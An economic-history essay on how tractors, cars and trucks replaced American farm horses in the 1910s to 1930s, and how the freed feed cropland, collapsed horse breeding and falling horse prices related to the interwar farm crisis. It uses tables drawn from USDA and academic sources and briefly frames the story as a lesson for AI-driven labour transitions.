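# Did the Tractor Deepen the Farm Crisis of the 1920s? Horse Feed, Farm Labor and Lessons for Forecasting AI Transitions

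## What was the interwar farm crisis, and why did horses matter to it?

The interwar farm crisis was a long period of low prices and low incomes in American agriculture. It began in the middle of 1920, when the high prices of the First World War fell, and did not fully end until the Second World War raised demand. Over the same decades, farmers and city firms replaced most of the country's horses and mules with tractors, cars and trucks. Those animals had eaten the harvest of roughly a quarter of American cropland. As they disappeared, growers of oats and hay lost a market, and land that had fed animals could be used to feed people when food was already cheap. It is still unclear how much this added to a slump that also had other causes. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question because it may also replace a kind of worker whose upkeep supports many other industries.

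### From the war boom to the second collapse

Farmers later remembered the years before 1914 as a golden age. *Rural Iowa in the 1920s and 1930s*, by Sage, cites one historian who dates it from 1898 and another who limits it to 1910 to 1914. Sage also thinks the country was close to a farm surplus by 1913 and that only the war delayed it.

The First World War doubled farm prices. Fighting held back farming in Europe, and growers in the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia sold crops to meet the shortage. *Agricultural Crises and Government Responses Between the World Wars* (Fishback, 2022) traces this pattern across the Atlantic economies. The US government guaranteed a minimum price for wheat and urged farmers to plow up their pastures, while bankers encouraged them to buy more land on credit.

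Prices then lost several supports within months of each other. European harvests recovered, and the wheat guarantee, by then $2.20 a bushel, lapsed on May 31, 1920. The Federal Reserve raised its discount rate, which made credit scarcer, and federal regulators let the railroads raise freight charges by a quarter or more. *Prices of Farm Products* gives an index of wholesale prices that fell from 276 in May 1920 to 151 in June 1921, where 100 is the average for 1910–14. Prices had also fallen sharply after earlier American wars.

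The table shows prices and incomes for farmers through the bottom of the Great Depression. The prices come from *Farm Family Living* (1937), a chart book of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The incomes come from *Economic Bases for the Agricultural Adjustment Act* (Ezekiel and Bean, 1933), in which two government economists defended the New Deal farm program.

| Year | Stage | Prices farmers received (1910–14 = 100) | Prices farmers paid (1910–14 = 100) | Received as % of paid | Gross farm income |
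|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Eve of the war | 101 | 100 | 101 | not in the series |
| 1919 | War boom | 213 | 202 | 105 | $16.9 billion |
| 1921 | First collapse | 125 | 152 | 82 | $8.9 billion |
| 1925 | Partial recovery | 156 | 157 | 99 | $12.0 billion |
| 1929 | Eve of the Depression | 146 | 153 | 95 | $11.9 billion |
| 1932 | Second collapse | 65 | 107 | 61 | $5.1 billion |

In 1921 the prices of farm products were still higher than before the war, but the prices of the goods farmers bought had risen much more. Economists use the term "farm terms of trade" for the prices of farm products divided by the prices of the goods farmers buy, or of manufactured goods.

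On this measure 1925 hardly looks like a crisis year, but an older version of the index, printed in Nourse (1929), *Agriculture*, puts the 1925 ratio at 92 instead of 99. Both versions also leave out taxes and hired labor. By Nourse's figures, taxes on farm property in 1925 were two and a half times their 1914 level, and farm wages were about two-thirds above their prewar average. Between 1925 and 1929 national income rose from about $82 billion to $91 billion, while gross farm income did not rise at all. The 1920s were therefore a decade of stagnation for farmers after one very sharp fall, and a deeper fall followed after 1929.

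### A quarter of the workforce

A slump in farming affected a much larger share of Americans then than it would today. In 1910 about 32 million people, 35 per cent of the population, lived on American farms, according to Olmstead and Rhode in *Farms and Farm Structure*. The farm population stayed between 30.5 and 32.5 million for the next thirty years while the cities grew. In 1920, when the census counted 106 million people, roughly three Americans in ten lived on farms.

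Agriculture's share of the workforce was a little lower, at about one-quarter of everyone in gainful employment, according to USDA's *Yearbook of the Department of Agriculture* (1921). In Britain it was about 7 per cent. Agriculture's share of US national income was smaller still, and Ezekiel and Bean's table shows it falling from 18.5 per cent in 1919 to 11 per cent in 1921.

These people worked on about 6.5 million farms. No single farmer grew enough to affect the price of wheat or hogs, so none had a reason to produce less to keep prices up.

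### Parity

Farmers asked for a return to the prewar ratio between the prices of what they sold and the prices of what they bought, a standard that came to be called "parity".

The campaign began in 1922 with a pamphlet, *Equality for Agriculture*, by George Peek and Hugh Johnson, two executives of the Moline Plow Company. Their firm depended on farmers having money to spend. They pointed out that a tariff already held up the prices of manufactured goods and proposed similar support for crops. Farmers would sell as much as they could at home at a protected price and export the rest at whatever price they could get. A fee on all producers would cover the loss on exports. Congress twice passed bills based on this plan, and President Calvin Coolidge vetoed both.

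The idea became law in another form in the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933. Congress made it national policy to restore the purchasing power that farm products had between August 1909 and July 1914, measured against the prices of goods farmers buy. (Tobacco had a later base period.) For example, corn averaged 64.2 cents a bushel in the base years. If the prices farmers pay have since risen by half, the parity price of corn is 64.2 × 1.5, or about 96 cents.

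Ezekiel and Bean justified the choice of years on economic grounds. They regarded 1909–14 as the last period when farm output and consumption were in balance and city and country could afford each other's goods. In their view, war demand and its aftermath had distorted everything since. Shepherd (1961), in *Appraisal of Alternative Concepts and Measures of Agricultural Parity Prices and Incomes*, describes a more accidental process. USDA's monthly record of farm prices began in 1909, and its statisticians were already using 1910–14 as their base when they first published the prices farmers paid, in 1928. Congress adopted that base. Shepherd quotes an earlier scholar's view that the economic case for parity was largely a rationalization. The base was generous to farmers, since farm prices had been rising relative to other prices for about a century and were close to their peak in the years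 before the war.

In Shepherd's own series, which adds interest, taxes and wages to the farmer's costs, the ratio was 99 in 1920, 83 in 1930 and 81 in 1940. One of USDA's price statisticians warned at the time that these ratios compare a fixed bundle of crops with a fixed bundle of purchases and leave out how much anyone grew or sold. They therefore don't measure how well farmers lived. A farmer whose new machine let him harvest twice as much could prosper at a ratio well below 100.

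### Horses in the farm economy around 1910

Before the tractor, American farmers grew most of their own fuel, because horses and mules pulled the plows, harrows, reapers and wagons, and ate oats, corn and hay. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that a mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year at the crop yields of the time, so a farmer with six horses needed about eighteen acres to feed them. From 1880 to 1920, draft animals on farms ate the crops from about 22 per cent of harvested American cropland, and animals in cities and mines ate the crops from another 5 per cent.

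These percentages refer to feed cropland, meaning cropland, not pasture, whose harvest went to horses and mules. It peaked in 1915 at about 93 million acres, of which 79 million fed animals on farms and 14 million fed animals elsewhere. Farm horses and mules also grazed the equivalent of roughly 80 million acres of pasture.

About 3.45 million horses lived off the farm in 1910. The Henry Ford's *Horse-Drawn Vehicles in the City* gives 130,000 for Manhattan and 74,000 for Chicago in 1900. Access (2007) reports an estimate that a city horse ate about 1.4 tons of oats and 2.4 tons of hay a year. At that rate, Manhattan's horses would have needed about 180,000 tons of oats and 310,000 tons of hay annually, nearly all of it from farms outside the city. Older figures for street railways, which used horses before electrification, are of the same order. Miami University's *Horsecars* (2013) reports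 that in 1881 these companies kept 100,000 horses and bought 150,000 tons of hay and 11 million bushels of grain, or 1.5 tons of hay and 110 bushels of grain per horse.

Engines affected farmers differently depending on whether they sold their horse feed or used it themselves. If a city stable bought a truck, a farmer who had sold it oats and hay had to find another buyer or plant something else. A farmer who fed his crop to his own team lost no sales when he bought a tractor, and he could use the same acres to raise wheat or hogs for the market. But he had to pay for the tractor and its gasoline, whereas he had grown his horses' feed himself.

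About 85 per cent of feed cropland in 1915 supported animals on farms. Many farmers bought hay, grain or young horses from their neighbors, but little of this feed left agriculture. Lost sales to the cities therefore accounted for only a small part of the effect of the horse's decline. The larger effect on prices, if there was one, came from farmers who each made a sensible change in how they used their own land and together sent more food to market.

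### Why a small surplus could do so much damage

In 1881, street railways bought oats to feed the horses that carried their passengers. Economists call this derived demand, meaning demand for a good that exists only because something else is in use. Derived demand can disappear even while the final service thrives, as it did when a street railway electrified its line and stopped buying oats but kept its passengers.

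Hay growing and horse breeding were upstream sectors, industries that supply what another activity uses up. Hay shows how exposed such a sector can be, because its output fell more than that of any other farm product tracked from 1899 in *The Output of Individual Products* (Barger and Landsberg, 1942).

When the land changed use, the effect on food prices depended on price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity demanded or supplied when the price changes by one per cent. Ezekiel and Bean give peanuts as a crop with fairly elastic demand. A harvest 10 per cent larger lowered the price by less than 10 per cent, so growers took in more money from a big crop than from a small one. Demand for potatoes was inelastic, meaning that buyers hardly changed the amount they bought when the price changed, so a small surplus caused a large fall in price. If a potato crop 10 per cent above normal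 pushed the price down by 20 per cent, for example, the elasticity would be one-half, and growers would receive 12 per cent less money for the larger crop (1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88).

People can switch from bread to milk or from potatoes to vegetables, but they can eat only so much, so lower prices do little to raise total food consumption. Ezekiel and Bean thought total American consumption of farm products was growing no faster than the population. Exports eased this limit somewhat. Most cotton was sold abroad, and foreign buyers of cotton responded to lower prices more readily than Americans did. But the country exported only about one-eighth of its farm production at the start of the 1920s, and foreign markets were about to become harder to enter.

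Supply was also inelastic, at least when prices were falling. Between February 1929 and February 1933 the prices farmers received fell by 64 per cent, but net farm production fell by less than 5 per cent. Over the same period manufacturers cut their output nearly in half, and wholesale prices outside agriculture fell by only 28 per cent. A factory owner could dismiss workers, but most farm labor came from the farmer's family, whom he had to feed whether or not they worked. Habit and equipment also slowed the switch between crops. Nourse observed that oats and hay had a fixed place in the crop rotations of the Midwestern corn belt, and that farmers there had found no fully satisfactory substitute even as the number of horses fell.

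### The rival explanations

In 1929, before the second collapse, Nourse listed four reasons for weak demand: the replacement of draft animals, foreign competition, Europe's slow recovery, and changes in what Americans ate and wore. Later accounts give four basic explanations for the crisis as a whole. The lost-feed explanation is that engines took away the market for oats and hay, so farmers used that land to grow surplus food. The saved-labor explanation is that tractors and other machines did the work of farm people who had no better work elsewhere. A broader explanation is that farmers in America and abroad produced too much for many reasons, of which the replacement of horses was only one. The fourth is that the war boom led farmers to borrow against prices that could not last.

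These accounts overlap, since land no longer needed to feed horses is one source of overproduction, and any fall in prices hurts a farmer with a mortgage more. They differ most on timing. Feed cropland began to decline gradually in 1915, but farm prices doubled over the next four years, then fell by two-fifths between 1920 and 1921. The slow decline in feed cropland cannot by itself explain such a sudden fall in prices. It is a better candidate for explaining why they recovered only partially afterward.

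## How fast did engines replace horses, and what became of the horse trade?

Engines took about forty years to replace horses on American farms, but farmers largely stopped raising young horses within ten. Olmstead and Rhode put the peak number of farm horses and mules at 26.7 million, in 1918. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, counts 14.5 million still on farms in 1940, but breeding had collapsed by 1923. The slow decline affected hay growers, whose sales depended on the number of living horses, and the fast one affected breeders, whose sales depended on demand for young horses.

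The number of work stock, meaning horses and mules aged three and older, did not peak until 1923, at 20.7 million, because colts born during the war were still reaching working age. When farm prices collapsed in 1920 and 1921, American farms had about as many working animals as they ever would.

### Cities, cars and the Fordson

Horses disappeared from the cities first. Census counts in USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) show that the number of horses off farms fell 46 per cent, from 3.18 million in 1910 to 1.71 million in 1920. Mules off farms increased over the decade, from 270,000 to 378,000. Olmstead and Rhode cite another series that falls from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925. Horses live about fifteen years, so either city owners sold many animals to farms in those five years or the two counts are not quite comparable.

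Cars spread on farms before tractors did. *Changes in Technology* (Barger and Landsberg, 1942) reports that farmers owned 2.1 million cars, 246,000 tractors and 139,000 trucks at the start of 1920. Cars took over the trips to town for which farmers had kept light driving horses, while tractors competed with the heavier horses that pulled plows.

Companies began selling gasoline tractors in 1902, but the first models weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and suited few farms. Henry Ford's Fordson was the first successful small tractor. It was built on an assembly line, cost less than $1,000 and went on sale in 1917, when World War I had made both horses and farm workers scarce. The number of tractors on farms rose from 51,000 at the start of 1917 to 343,000 four years later.

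Then farm prices fell, and farmers bought fewer tractors. The number of tractors grew by 97,000 during 1920 but by only 30,000 during 1921. Ford responded in January 1922 by cutting the price of the Fordson from $625 to $395. White, an economic historian of the tractor, notes that International Harvester was the only large competitor to match the cut, and that both firms' sales boomed for the rest of the decade.

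### Why farms kept both horses and tractors

Plowing needed more power than any other job on the farm. White cites an estimate that plowing accounted for 60 per cent of the power used in a year to grow wheat, and many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for it. A machine that could only plow was therefore worth buying if it cost less than keeping those extra horses.

The Fordson and its rivals could do only a limited range of work on a corn farm. Corn and cotton grow in rows, and farmers had to cultivate them, going between the rows several times a season to kill weeds. Early tractors were too low to pass over the growing plants and crushed them with their wheels. In 1921, three Illinois writers quoted by Barger and Landsberg listed plowing, disking, harrowing and road work as suitable for tractors. They considered sowing and cutting small grains doubtful, and they ruled out planting,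 cultivating and husking corn. Barger and Landsberg note that the writers were already too cautious about grain, since many wheat farmers were using tractors to sow and harvest.

*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that a tractor could do 77 per cent of field operations in growing common grains but only 38 per cent in row crops. A typical corn farm could run entirely on five or six horses, and with a tractor it still needed four to six for the jobs the tractor could not do. A farmer who bought a tractor could therefore have sold one or two horses at most.

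A survey of Minnesota farmers shows the same thing. *Sources of Power on Minnesota Farms* (Cavert 1930) uses replies collected in March 1929 from 538 farms, which were larger and better equipped than the state average. Tractors had displaced an average of 2.0 horses on the farms that had them, but only 0.2 on those with 50 to 99 acres of crops. More than 80 per cent of the pulling these tractors did was plowing and other work to prepare the soil. Farms with tractors had more horses than farms without them, 6.1 against 5.1, because they were bigger, but each horse served 31 acres of crops instead of 23.

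These figures suggest that tractors caused only part of the decline in horses in the 1920s. There were about 827,000 tractors on American farms at the start of 1929. If each replaced two horses, they would have displaced about 1.7 million animals, but the number of farm horses and mules had fallen by about 7 million since 1918. Minnesota may not have been typical, and owners there expected to give up another horse each by 1934. Still, much of the fall must have come from cars and trucks and from farmers raising fewer colts.

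#### The Farmall and its improvements

International Harvester was working on a tractor for row crops by 1919. Its executives lost patience and voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, but it continued with special funds set aside by the company's president. The resulting tractor, the Farmall, stood high off the ground and had wheels that a farmer could move in or out to fit between the rows. Historians date it to 1924 or 1925 because, according to Gross, the company built 214 prototypes in 1924 and began commercial production the next year.

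Other improvements made the tractor useful for more jobs:

- The power take-off, which International Harvester introduced in 1922, was a shaft that carried power from the engine directly to the machine being towed. Earlier implements had drawn their power from a wheel rolling along the ground.
- A power lift, from 1927, raised the implement at the end of each row, so the farmer no longer had to lift it by hand.
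- Rubber tires, from 1932, saved fuel and let tractors haul loads along roads. They were on 14 per cent of new tractors in 1935 and 83 per cent in 1939.
- A smaller and cheaper general-purpose tractor, from 1934, suited farms that had only one horse or mule to replace.

General-purpose tractors of the Farmall type made up less than 1 per cent of sales in 1925, 38 per cent in 1930 and 85 per cent in 1940.

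#### Scale and scope

Gross uses this history to separate two reasons why a new technology may spread slowly. One is scale, the share of possible users who have adopted it. The other is scope, the range of jobs it can do, which determines who the possible users are. Most economists who had studied the tractor focused on scale, looking at farm size, credit and the price of labor, and treated a tractor as equally useful everywhere.

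Gross compared 1,033 counties in twelve Midwestern states to test whether scope mattered. Between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat went with an extra rise of 0.4 percentage points in the share of farms with tractors, so a county with 30 per cent of its land in wheat gained about 8 points more than one with 10 per cent. The share of land in corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. Gross measured crop shares in 1925, so later tractor purchases could not have influenced them. Gross also adjusted for farm size, mortgage debt, distance from dealers and New Deal spending, and the result held. The age of the tractors in use in 1940 fits this pattern, since wheat counties still had many built before 1930, while those in corn counties were mostly newer.

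The historian Sally Clarke instead attributed the delay in the corn belt to a shortage of cash and credit, which she argued lasted until the New Deal supported prices and lending. About half the farms large enough to profit from a tractor in 1929 did not have one. If she is right, the farm crisis itself held back the tractor. Gross replies that farmers in the Dakotas bought tractors quickly in the 1920s, even though wheat prices had collapsed and foreclosures were very common there. Gross also notes that about 80 per cent of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930, but only about a quarter had a tractor. The car comparison is weaker evidence, since a family might buy a car for reasons unrelated to farm profits. But a shortage of credit does not easily explain why wheat counties led in one decade and corn counties in the next. The slump in sales in 1921 shows that money affected when farmers bought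 tractors, but the design of the machine determined which farms could use one at all.

Gross also estimates what would have happened if tractors had spread through corn country as fast as through wheat country. In 1930 about 32 per cent of Midwestern farms would have had one, instead of 26 per cent, and the work saved would have equaled about a tenth of the region's hired farm labor. By 1940 there would have been almost no difference. This rough projection from the county averages suggests that the lack of a row-crop tractor delayed adoption in the Midwest by several years.

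Most tractor owners kept some horses even after the Farmall was introduced. In 1940, 18.6 per cent of American farms had both a tractor and work animals, and only 4.5 per cent had a tractor alone. About 24 per cent had neither, and some hired a neighbor with a machine. According to Csorba, about a third of farms in 1956 still used a horse or mule at least one day a year, mainly for light work such as planting and cultivating.

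### Three measures of speed

How fast engines replaced horses depends on what one counts. The table gives three measures from Olmstead and Rhode.

| Measure | 1920 | Mid-1920s | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with a tractor | 3.6% | 7.4% | 13.5% | 23.1% |
| Tractors' share of farm horsepower | 10.8% | – | 40.0% | 64.8% |
| Horses' share of new power capacity | – | 15–30% | – | – |

In the mid-1920s more than nine farms in ten had no tractor, yet horses already made up less than a third of the power farmers were adding. Horses' share of new power fell before their share of total power because horses last a long time. Suppose a district has 1,000 horses and each works for fifteen years, so farmers need to replace about 67 a year. If tractors start to meet four-fifths of that need, demand for new horses drops by the same share at once. But tractors supply only about 5 per cent of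 the district's power after one year and take almost ten years to supply half.

The share of farms with a tractor rose most slowly because large farms bought first, and because a tractor in 1920 could pull as much as about ten horses. This measure gives each farm equal weight, whether it is a big wheat farm with a tractor or a small cotton farm without one. Tractors replaced some animal power and also added to the total. Between 1920 and 1930 the horsepower of farm animals fell by about a fifth, but total horsepower on farms rose by 17 per cent.

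The figure for new capacity probably overstates the change somewhat, because Olmstead and Rhode measured new tractors by the power they delivered through a belt to a stationary machine. Tractors had less power when pulling a plow. Those in Cavert's survey averaged 21.6 horsepower at the belt and 11.2 when pulling. At that ratio, horses would have supplied roughly 25 to 45 per cent of new pulling power in the mid-1920s, still far below their share of the power already on farms, which was 60 per cent as late as 1930.

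### How cheap horses delayed the tractor

Olmstead and Rhode analyze the horse as durable capital, which an owner buys once and uses for years, like a truck. The supply of such goods changes slowly. A colt could not start work until about four years after its parents mated, and a horse already on the farm kept eating and working until it died. Farmers seldom sent old horses to slaughter. In 1940 federally inspected plants killed only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms, and Olmstead and Rhode think affection for the animals was one reason.

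When tractors became better and cheaper, demand for horses fell, but the number of horses hardly changed at first, so their price fell. A grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, after adjustment for inflation. Feed, the main expense of keeping a horse, also became cheaper, partly because tractors helped farmers produce more crops. A farmer choosing between a team and a tractor in 1925 therefore found both cheaper than before.

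This explains why many economists in the older research found only small differences between the cost of farming with horses and with tractors, which seemed to show that the tractor had no great advantage. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the costs were close only temporarily. Horse prices had fallen until horses could compete, but at those prices few people would raise new ones, so the cheap supply would run out.

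Low prices also spread to places with hardly any tractors. Dealers traded horses and mules nationwide, and prices in different regions moved together. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of horses there had halved since 1920. Tractors suited to cotton were just coming onto the market, and they had to compete with animals that northern farms and cities no longer wanted. Records in a California archive show that some Caterpillar tractor dealers took horses in part payment and shipped them south to keep them off the local market.

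Cheap animals were only one cause of the South's delay. Cotton growers still needed many people to pick the crop by hand, and many growers contracted by the year with sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's plot for a share of the harvest. A landowner who plowed by tractor would still have had to keep those families for the picking season. In Texas and Oklahoma, where migrant workers picked much of the cotton, tractors spread quickly in the 1930s. By 1940, 14.9 per cent of farms in the census region that includes those two states had tractors, compared with 3.6 per cent in the four states to the east of it. Horse prices moved together across regions, so they cannot account for much of that gap.

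### The collapse of horse breeding

Breeders had reason to stop raising colts long before farmers had reason to sell their teams. Olmstead and Rhode show this with the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one. If it costs $100 to raise a colt and a grown horse sells for $80, the ratio is 0.8, and a farmer who needs a horse does better to buy one than to raise one. Economists use a similar ratio, Tobin's q, to predict when firms will invest in new equipment.

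They started from a 1912 survey in which USDA asked its crop reporters what it cost to raise a horse to the age of three. They then estimated the cost in other years by two methods, using changes in the prices of grain, hay, labor, land and credit. For 1914 to 1960, they compared yearly changes in the ratio of horse prices to rearing costs with yearly changes in breeding, measured as colts under one year old divided by all horses and mules. They allowed changes in the price ratio to affect breeding in the same year and the following three. A lasting 10 per cent fall in the price ratio cut the colt ratio by 6.8 per cent on one estimate of costs and 9.2 per cent on the other. Seven colts per hundred animals, for example, would fall to about six and a half.

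The ratio fell much more than that after the war. In March 1929 a Minnesota horse in its prime sold for $9.10 per hundred pounds, the same as a hog. Cavert thought horses would have to bring 20 to 25 per cent more per pound than hogs or beef cattle before farmers would raise enough of them.

Minnesota's tax assessors counted the animals every year, and their figures show how sudden the collapse was:

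| Year | Colts under one year | Share of grown horses and mules over 16 years old |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 52,107 | 16.7% |
| 1919 | 44,242 | 17.1% |
| 1921 | 18,314 | 17.9% |
| 1923 | 15,037 | 21.5% |
| 1927 | 20,760 | 29.5% |

The number of colts fell by 71 per cent in six years, but there were more grown horses and mules in 1923 than in 1917. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the national average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Cavert calculated that the colts born in 1923 and 1924 could maintain only about 62 per cent of the horses and mules alive in 1929, and USDA was by then warning of a shortage.

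Stallion owners left the business just as quickly. Stallions were hard to handle, so few farmers kept one and most paid to breed their mares to someone else's. About half the states required owners to register any stallion they offered to the public. Registrations in six major breeding states peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s they were typically less than a third of their level ten years earlier. Missouri and its neighbors had the most to lose, since they had long raised horses and mules for regions that bred too few of their own.

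Stallion registrations are an imperfect measure of demand. They fell by 16 per cent across 22 states in 1922, according to USDA, but some states were also changing the law to exclude stallions that were not purebred. In Pennsylvania, which had such a law, total registrations fell by 45 per cent but purebred registrations by only 10 per cent. Purebred registrations across all 22 states fell by about 11 per cent, which is probably a better guide to how many breeders were giving up because of the market.

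The tractor was only one reason for the collapse. Minnesota's colt numbers were already falling in 1918, when the country had only 85,000 tractors. Cavert blames both the spread of engines and a surplus of horses that breeders had built up during the 1910s. Horse breeding had gone through such cycles before, including a sharp cut after prices fell in the 1890s, and it recovered a little in the mid-1930s. Without engines, a smaller boom and bust would probably still have happened, but engines prevented a full recovery.

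### Blacksmiths, harness makers and hay dealers

Around the time of the First World War, every country community had a blacksmith, and shoeing horses was a large part of the work. Farm Collector's *Change Comes to the Blacksmith Shop* describes how blacksmiths, like the makers of buggies, harness and whips, began to suffer as people gave up their driving horses. In August 1918 a trade magazine for car and tractor repairers ran an article on how some smiths were coping. Many others carried on as before, according to Farm Collector, although a few foresaw the change. In Reading, Pennsylvania, the city directory listed only seven blacksmiths by the early 1930s, and American Farriers Journal's *Examining the Affect of the Automobile on Horseshoeing in a Pennsylvania Town* reports that three of them still shod horses. One town's directory cannot show how many smiths the country lost or how many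 became mechanics.

The fall in the number of non-farm horses between 1910 and 1920 cut hay dealers' annual sales by roughly 3.5 million tons of hay and 2 million tons of oats, if each horse ate the ration that Access reports for a city horse. Horses in small towns may have eaten less, so the true loss was probably somewhat smaller. Most of the loss came during the war boom, when high grain prices gave growers an easy alternative.

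Olmstead and Rhode note that the money farmers spent on feed, harness, stallions and vets had mostly stayed within the farm sector. Money spent on tractors and gasoline left it. The Horse Association of America, which campaigned against the tractor, claimed that this loss of self-sufficiency had caused many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s. That is hard to believe as a general explanation, because only 3.6 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1920 and 7.4 per cent in 1925.

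### The shakeout among tractor makers

Many tractor makers failed as well. Six firms were making tractors in 1905, 61 in 1915 and 186 in 1921. About two-thirds of them left the business between 1921 and 1924, before tractors had displaced most of the horses. Olmstead and Rhode mainly blame the collapse in crop prices, which stopped farmers from buying machinery, and Ford's price cut of 1922, which left smaller firms unable to compete.

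Ford sold 44 per cent of all wheeled tractors in the 1920s, by White's figures, but stopped making them in 1928 because it needed the factory space for its new Model A car. Older companies that sold a full range of farm implements increased their share of wheeled tractor sales from about 26 per cent in 1921 to 96 per cent in 1929, when International Harvester alone had 60 per cent. Olmstead and Rhode infer that an implement company could learn to build engines more easily than a car company could learn what farmers needed. Implement companies already had rural dealers, who passed on their customers' complaints and ideas.

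With so few sellers left, tractor prices became less flexible. Makers had cut them sharply in the slump of the early 1920s but changed them little between 1929 and 1933, while the prices farmers received fell by more than half, so a tractor cost far more bushels of wheat than before. The number of tractors on farms stayed at about 1.02 million from 1932 to 1934, and in the worst years of the Depression horses temporarily regained some of their lost share of new farm power.

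## How much cropland did the missing horses free?

Between 1915 and 1930 the decline in horses and mules freed about 28 million acres of American cropland, roughly 8 per cent of the acreage harvested. Olmstead and Rhode take this figure from a USDA series in which the cropland used to feed these animals falls from 93 million acres to 65 million. USDA's statisticians calculated the acreage indirectly. They counted the animals, estimated what each one ate and worked out how many acres it took to grow that much. Economists who made similar calculations in the 1920s got totals ranging from 15 to 28 million acres because they covered different years and made different assumptions about feeding.

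### City horses first, farm horses later

Farm animals needed 79 million acres of feed cropland in 1915 and 63 million in 1930, a fall of 16 million. Cars and trucks, not tractors, replaced the animals in cities and mines, whose feed took 14 million acres in 1915 and only 2 million in 1930. These animals used 15 per cent of feed cropland in 1915 but account for 12 million of the 28 million acres freed, or 43 per cent.

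The table shows when the land became free. The totals come from Olmstead and Rhode's yearly figures in *Cropland-acreage harvested and indexes of cropland use and production per acre*. The split between farm and city animals comes from an earlier version of the series, in USDA (1949), *Farm Production, Practices, Costs, and Returns*, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| Period | Total acres freed (millions) | From animals on farms | From animals off farms |
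|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–20 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 1920–25 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 1925–30 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 1930–40 | 22 | 20 | 1 |
| 1940–60 | 38 | – | – |

When farm prices fell sharply in 1920, less than 1 per cent of harvested cropland had been freed from growing feed. All of that land had fed animals off the farm, since farm animals used as much cropland in 1920 as in 1915. Animals off the farm still accounted for two-thirds of the land freed by 1925, but farm animals accounted for nearly all of the land freed after that.

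Feed cropland declined about as fast in the 1920s as in the next two decades. The decline freed 25 million acres in the 1920s, 22 million in the 1930s and 24 million in the 1940s. An essay in Historical Statistics of the United States draws attention to the rapid decline after 1930, which accounted for about two-thirds of the land freed by 1960.

Tractors were responsible for only part of the land freed on farms. If Cavert's Minnesota survey is a guide to the whole country, tractors had displaced about 1.7 million horses by 1929, which would have needed 5 or 6 million acres, about a fifth of that land. The true share may be larger, since tractors did more of the work on wheat farms and some farmers stopped raising colts because they expected to buy a tractor later.

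### From horses to acres

USDA assumed that a grown farm horse in the 1910s ate 1.8 tons of hay a year, along with 1,600 pounds of shelled corn and half that weight of oats. A bushel of oats weighs 32 pounds and a bushel of shelled corn 56 pounds, so the grain came to 25 bushels of oats and about 29 bushels of corn. An average acre at the time yielded roughly 30 bushels of oats, 26 bushels of corn or 1.25 tons of hay. One horse therefore needed:

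- 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83 acres of oats
- 28.6 ÷ 26 = 1.10 acres of corn
- 1.8 ÷ 1.25 = 1.44 acres of hay

That makes about 3.4 acres per farm work animal. At this rate, the 20.7 million work animals on farms in 1923 needed about 70 million acres. Colts and other young animals ate less, and adding them brings the total close to the 76 million acres in USDA's table for farm animals that year. USDA assumed that a city horse ate about a third more than a farm horse, so each city horse needed about 4.5 acres.

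Farms freed little cropland at first because the early decline in horses and mules came from farmers breeding fewer colts. The number of horses and mules on farms fell by 2.9 million between 1918 and 1923, while the number old enough to work was still rising. If young animals ate as much as grown horses, that decline would have freed about 10 million acres. But USDA counted a young animal as only a fraction of a grown one, and its figure for cropland used to feed farm horses and mules fell by just 3 million acres.

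The series is based on animal counts and standard rations, so it cannot show what happened in a particular year. In the drought of 1934, total harvested area fell from 340 to 304 million acres, while feed cropland fell from 59 to 57 million, in line with its usual trend. Farmers short of hay and grain presumably fed their horses differently that year, but a fixed ration does not reflect this.

### What economists estimated in the 1920s

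Cavert collected three earlier estimates. G. F. Warren and F. A. Pearson, of the New York State College of Agriculture, published one of them in 1926. They started from the share of each crop that horses and mules ate in 1919 and assumed that this share had fallen in proportion to the number of animals. They concluded that 18 million acres, or 5 per cent of the country's cropland, had become free by the start of 1926.

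W. I. King, who was studying the gasoline engine's effect on farm incomes, used a simpler method. He allowed each animal 3⅓ acres, made up of 1⅓ acres of hay, 1⅓ of oats and ⅔ of corn, and found that the decline in animals had freed nearly 21 million acres between 1920 and 1928. Cavert's table of animal numbers gives a lower figure. It shows that horses and mules on farms fell from 25.3 million in 1920 to 20.0 million in 1928, and at 3⅓ acres each, those 5.3 million animals account for 17.7 million acres. King must have counted almost a million more missing animals, perhaps by including those in cities.

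The USDA economist O. E. Baker made the lowest estimate in 1928, when he put the land freed since 1918 at 15 million acres, only about 2.3 acres for each animal missing from farms. In *A Graphic Summary of American Agriculture*, Baker (1931) raised the figure to between 20 and 25 million acres and credited both the car and the tractor. The number of missing animals had risen only to a little over 7 million, so most of the increase came from allowing more land per animal.

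The table compares these estimates with USDA's later series for the same years.

| Estimate | Years | Acres freed (millions) | Acres freed in USDA's later series (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, in 1928 | 1918–28 | 15 | 22 |
| Warren and Pearson | 1919–26 | 18 | 15 |
| King | 1920–28 | nearly 21 | 20 |
| Cavert, fewer animals only | 1918–29 | nearly 22 | 25 |
| Cavert, with smaller rations | 1918–29 | 28 | 25 |

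Warren and Pearson's figure is probably too high for its period, because their method assumed that a missing colt freed as much cropland as any other missing animal, and colts made up most of the early decline.

### Cavert's 28 million acres

Cavert extended Warren and Pearson's calculation to the start of 1929 and also accounted for the remaining horses eating less, which the others had left out. They ate less because cars had taken over road trips and tractors had taken over some of the heaviest field work. In records from New York farms, the grain fed per horse fell 21 per cent, from 3,134 pounds a year in 1914–18 to 2,485 pounds in 1922–26.

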